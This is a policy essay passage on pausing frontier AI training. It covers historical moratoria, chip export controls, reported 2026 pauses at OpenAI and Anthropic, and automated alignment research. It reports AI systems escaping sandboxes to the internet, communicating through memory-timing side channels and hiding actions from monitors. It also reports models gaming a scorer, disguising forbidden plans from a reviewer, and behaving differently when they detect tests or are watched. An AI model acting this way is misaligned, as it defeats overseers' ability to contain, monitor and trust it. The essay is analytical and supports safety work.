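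The level at which Plan A stops is a greater concern. Plan A's pause begins at the end of takeoff, when AI makes research ten times as fast, while Gan's begins at the start. A secret project could therefore advance much more quickly during Plan A's pause. Plan A would give safety researchers far more capable systems to study, but the agreement would have to hold during the most dangerous part of the process.

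### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) warned in 2023 that a pause could become indefinite. People would then permanently lose the benefits of advanced AI, including any medical advances. The risk depends partly on who decides when the pause ends and what evidence they require.

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last as long as the danger does, possibly for decades. They suggest governments could lift it once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and agree on which methods work. They also mention controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. With enough conditions, someone could always find a reason to continue the pause, and officials would take more blame for ending it too early than too late.

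A fixed end date would prevent that but could force governments to let training resume while AI was still unsafe. They could instead make the pause expire unless the participating countries renew it, and publish the tests that would justify ending it. Politicians would still have to make the hard judgement about safety, but opponents would have regular opportunities to challenge it.

Falling training costs make a permanent pause less likely to succeed and more intrusive. Inspectors would begin with a few hundred large data centres and might eventually have to search small offices. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could one day have to choose between risking that a secret project succeeds and taking the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Governments would avoid that choice only if safety researchers succeeded before training became too cheap to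 police.

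## What past moratoria, export controls and the 2026 pauses achieved

No government has enforced a limit on AI training runs, so there is no direct evidence of how well one works. But scientists and governments have halted or restricted other dangerous work, and in 2026 two AI companies halted some of their own. These cases give some idea of what people do with a pause and how much easier the restricted work becomes in the meantime.

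### Seven months without certain DNA experiments

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Most other work could go on. Laboratories seem to have complied, although nobody could enforce the request.

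The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with doing much to keep the research from advancing faster than people's understanding of its risks.

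One of the main safety ideas was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. It took the microbiologist Roy Curtiss until 1976 to produce a strain that the NIH would approve. The seven-month moratorium therefore produced a plan and the outline of some rules, while much of the technical work came later. By then, biologists had a strong reason to want the weakened bacteria, because the guidelines required them for some of the riskier experiments.

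The halt did not keep the technique hard to use, and Berg's group had not intended it to. By 1978, scientists working with Genentech had used it to make human insulin in bacteria. The technique's spread did little harm because the experiments proved much safer than Berg's group had feared, and the NIH soon relaxed most of its rules. The case is weak evidence about whether a few months would be enough to make AI safe if it is as dangerous as supporters of a pause believe.

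Agreement was also easier to reach in 1974 because the biologists were a small group who depended on the same funders and journals, and few of them had products to sell. According to Homeland Security Newswire, commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to.

### Three years without funding for riskier viruses

In October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading between mammals. Accidents at government laboratories that summer, including one with anthrax, had made officials nervous. The pause lasted until December 2017. It halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten of them continue.

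During the three-year pause on funding for gain-of-function research, officials mainly worked out how to decide which projects to fund. A contractor analyzed the risks and benefits, an advisory board made recommendations, and the government set up a panel to review such projects before funding them. This work was useful, but it didn't make the experiments much safer. It didn't settle the argument either. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again until they had a stricter policy.

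Viruses kept getting easier to build during the American pause on virus research. Canadian researchers rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. The pause did not apply to them because it covered only federally funded research on three kinds of virus. A pause on AI training that covered one country or one method would leave similar gaps, and software is easier to send between countries than virus samples are.

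Both biological pauses gave people time to write rules, but they do not show that a pause speeds up safety research, because neither came with a large research programme. Advocates who expect an AI pause to produce better alignment methods are hoping for a result that neither pause was designed to achieve.

### Enriching uranium after it became cheap

Nuclear weapons are a better test of whether governments can keep a technology hard to build. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that bombs need, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90 percent. During the Second World War, the United States did much of its enrichment by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was then the largest building in the world.

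In the 1950s, scientists developed a practical centrifuge, which separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast. The uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the unit engineers use to measure enrichment. Each unit takes roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours by diffusion and about 50 by centrifuge. Spread over a year, that work would draw 1.4 megawatts by diffusion but only 29 kilowatts by centrifuge, as much as two dozen American homes. Real diffusion plants drew far more than 1.4 megawatts because they had to be enormous to work at all, while a centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

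Centrifuge designs also leaked. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan took plans from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to make weapons. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran built an enrichment site inside a mountain, and North Korea surprised visiting American scientists in 2010 by showing them a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

Even so, controls caused long delays. Governments inspected declared plants, restricted exports of special steel and electronics, and intercepted shipments. Libya spent years buying parts and gave up in 2003 without a working plant. Iran received its first designs and components in 1987 and began enriching uranium at its main site only in 2006. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

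Export controls are only part of the reason nuclear weapons haven't spread further. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued in 2014 that small teams in many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, most countries have no bomb mainly because they don't want one. American protection helps explain why US allies don't. Powerful AI would be harder to give up than nuclear weapons, because it would also bring wealth and governments could expect it to help cure diseases.

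The electricity needed to build dangerous AI is also falling much faster than it did for uranium enrichment. Switching to centrifuges cut the electricity needed for enrichment about 50-fold, and governments then had decades to adapt. If each year better methods cut the operations needed for a given AI capability threefold and data centres become 34 percent more efficient, the electricity needed falls 50-fold in under three years. Stolen model weights are also a finished product, while anyone who wants a bomb must still obtain and handle uranium.

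### Looking for past overhangs

None of these technologies advanced suddenly after a pause, as AI might if developers had an overhang of unused chips. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for examples of an overhang in other technologies and found none. This suggests that sudden jumps after a pause are less of a general rule in technology than some critics assume.

A reader of the AI Impacts article objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so very little builds up during a pause for researchers to use later. AI may depend more on compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. This is a good objection, and it fits the biological pauses, since Berg's colleagues could not have made up for seven lost months just by buying more equipment in 1975.

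The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a closer match, because it stopped the tests but let laboratories keep designing weapons. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest ever, at 50 megatons. The burst looks like the release of stored-up progress, though Soviet leaders also wanted to frighten the West, and it may only have brought testing back to where it would have been anyway. Even this example shows only that progress can arrive suddenly when a pause ends, not that a pause leads to more progress in total.

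### Chip export controls on China

American export controls are the closest real test of making compute harder to get. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department banned the sale to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and much of the equipment used to make such chips. The controls were meant to keep AI harder to build in China than elsewhere. They were not a pause, because Chinese developers never stopped training models.

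Nvidia soon designed chips to fit the rules. The ban covered chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The Commerce Department banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has plenty of memory. The H20 is therefore poor for training models but good for running them, much like the chips proposed for a hardwired pause.

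The rules also changed with politics. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 if the government received 25 percent. The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. A barrier meant to last ten years would have to survive several such reversals.

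Smuggling also weakened the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median is nearly five times the 29,000 H100s that could carry out a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days. The chips were spread among many buyers, so no one buyer may have been able to use them all for a single run. But even the lowest estimate is enough to fill a 10,000-chip site, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as the smallest that can be reliably detected. A treaty would need to track chips much more closely than these controls did.

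The export controls still seem to have had a substantial effect. IFP estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, a gap that would be hard to explain by spending alone. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. But American companies buy far more chips than anyone else, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the controls.

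The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI puts the average at about seven months, and Anthropic's chief executive estimates six to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Hardware controls are therefore seriously limited as a barrier, because they did not stop Chinese developers from learning from American models.

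A rough calculation shows why higher prices alone can't hold a barrier for long. If controls make compute $p$ times as expensive for somebody, they delay the date on which that person can afford a given model by

$$\frac{\ln p}{\ln(h \cdot a)}$$

years, where $h$ and $a$ are again the yearly gains from hardware and software. With $h$ at 1.49 and $a$ at 3, doubling the price gains under six months, and raising it tenfold gains about 18 months. After that, the model is as affordable as it would have been without the controls.

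Controls on chipmaking equipment can slow $h$ itself. If Chinese developers got no improvement in price-performance for five years while others gained 49 percent a year, their compute would end up about seven times as expensive as everyone else's. Training would still get cheaper, though more slowly, because methods would keep improving. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would later weaken any control that depends on a few foreign suppliers.

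Mowshowitz lists the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts as three chip export bills that Amodei supports. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, which would address smuggling more directly than another list of banned products. The same technology could help inspectors enforce a pause, so export controls may be useful practice for one.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

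OpenAI halted reinforcement learning in both of its pauses. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The stage is risky because the model often needs to run programs or use other tools while it practises.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | A research model got limited access to the internet |
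| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Main change | Stronger isolation and much more monitoring | Training with no access to the live internet |

The August pause was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had already stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters right after the attack. The company then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume, and prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new, more secure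 environments.

The company also expanded its monitoring, which had missed many training runs and tests that used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI models for investigation. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff who can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes should stop the work.

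OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. This could delay the company for longer than the pause did. If all its research compute had that overhead, OpenAI would need 20 percent more chips to do the same work. When compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it takes about seven weeks to grow by that much. The actual delay is probably shorter because not all research needs this monitoring.

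Despite the August work and the new network controls, there was another escape on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident. The company had been hardening its systems for two months by then, so either it had not finished or it had underestimated how many ways out there were.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, which let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, according to OpenAI's account quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that in one test, agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged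 information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. The company fixed the weaknesses and now trains its models offline, where they practise on stored copies of web pages.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models for these attacks. That supports Amodei's view that time is more valuable once capable models exist, at least for security work. A team with only GPT-4 could not have found many of these flaws. But a stronger model may find flaws that the current ones missed, so the company will have to repeat the attacks.

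Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

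The August pause did not settle whether the models themselves were safe. Better containment reduces the damage a badly behaved model can do, but it doesn't change what the model will try to do. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and on 28 September, during the second pause, it halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The halt is a sign that the researchers still worried about what OpenAI's models might try to do.

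### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had incidents too. In July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. In November it decided to delay its next model, although no incident had forced it to. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wanted to hold the company to a higher standard.

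Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. This makes the delay partly conditional, but Anthropic itself judges whether the condition has been met.

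Moving staff to safety work may matter more than the six-week pause itself. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more, including some senior technical leaders. They can continue this work after training resumes. They also come mostly from teams that make models more capable, so the move slows capabilities research while speeding up safety research. This resembles the most effective version of Gan's pause, in which the developer puts its freed resources into safety.

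Much of the work is again on security. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the reports don't specify how many were serious. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers. It has built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to protect its research methods in the same way. If these measures work, they would help keep dangerous AI hard to build, because rivals could not copy the weights or methods as easily.

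These pauses barely changed how hard dangerous AI is to build. If the cost of training a fixed capability falls about 4.5-fold a year, it falls by 4 percent in 11 days, 6 percent in two weeks and 16 percent in six weeks. Pauses this short leave little overhang, but they also leave little time for research that takes longer than fixing software. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that the company benefits mostly from the work its staff do during the delay and very little from those capabilities arriving later.

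Competition makes longer pauses difficult. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a company that waits loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after the largest stock market launch on record, so investors did not prevent it. But a leading company can keep its position through a six-week delay, and nobody has yet tried a six-month one.

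Outside evaluators could make such promises easier to believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Mowshowitz says the evaluators are not getting everything they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Treaty inspectors would meet the same resistance, and probably more of it, because they would also represent a rival government.

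### How fast safety research can go

How quickly researchers learn to align AI systems matters most in Gan's model, but it is much harder to measure than the number of flaws security teams fix. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides at least a partial measurement. In its experiment, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults, such as deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

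For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, invented training methods, and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU per attempt. A separate program then scored the result. For each benchmark, it calculated

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that left any one of them unimproved therefore scored zero, however well it did on the others.

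The agents improved the models on all ten faults. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents didn't come close to removing every fault. In two comparison runs on one fault, giving in to false beliefs, the complete system achieved 23 and 29 percent of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

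The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents could do so repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of so many noisy scores will be partly luck. Perhaps more important, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

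In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 by writing training data for it. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. Developers will need roughly this kind of correction, with a weaker model correcting a stronger one, if AI systems become more capable than the people who build them. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten faults.

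Some of this research could continue under even a very strict pause. A half-hour attempt on an H200 at 40 percent of peak speed takes about $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Even 1,601 such attempts, the number of methods that Chen and colleagues examined, would take about $10^{21}$, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to require approval. The agents need a capable model to run on, but the treaty would allow people to keep using existing ones. A government could therefore limit large training runs without stopping experiments like these, though a ban on all training would stop them.

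The results are encouraging for faults that researchers can already measure, but they are much weaker evidence about the faults that worry people most, such as a model hiding its goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with a serious mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made the next model safe. During a conditional pause, this would be worse than no progress, because governments could end the pause too early.

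Agents can also cheat. A monitor caught them in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. In a few cases, they tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring itself.

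Safety research is also limited by how long experiments take. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt took half an hour. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and every test of a fix would then take at least that long. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will therefore improve more slowly than AI's abilities, for which feedback is easier to get. If so, the gap between the two would grow during normal development, and a pause in capability research would be one way to stop that. The pause would have to last many months to allow for such slow experiments.

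### When models learn to notice the tests

Safety researchers may also be losing their existing tools. They mostly check a model by watching how it behaves in tests and by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning that it produces before acting. Rodriguez reports that evaluators found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the evaluators had told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

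Rodriguez argues for a slowdown and describes the tests only briefly. A model that writes less when someone is watching may be hiding a plan, or it may have learned that its readers prefer short answers. Either way, evaluators have less to read and can't be sure that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere.

The automated researchers depend on the same kind of evidence. They improve a model until it does better on benchmarks and audits, but a model that detects an audit might do better without becoming safer. Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this by rejecting methods that made their larger models more aware of being tested. This keeps training from increasing that awareness but doesn't address any the model already has.

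OpenAI's new monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, so it depends less on what the model writes. Mathur reports that before Anthropic adopts a significant new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make a model harder to monitor. Neither company has shown how well these measures will work on a model much stronger than Astra.

Losing such tools can make a pause less valuable, because Gan's plan fails if half of what researchers learn stops being useful along the way. Astra is only one model, but its behaviour makes it harder to assume that today's methods will keep working.
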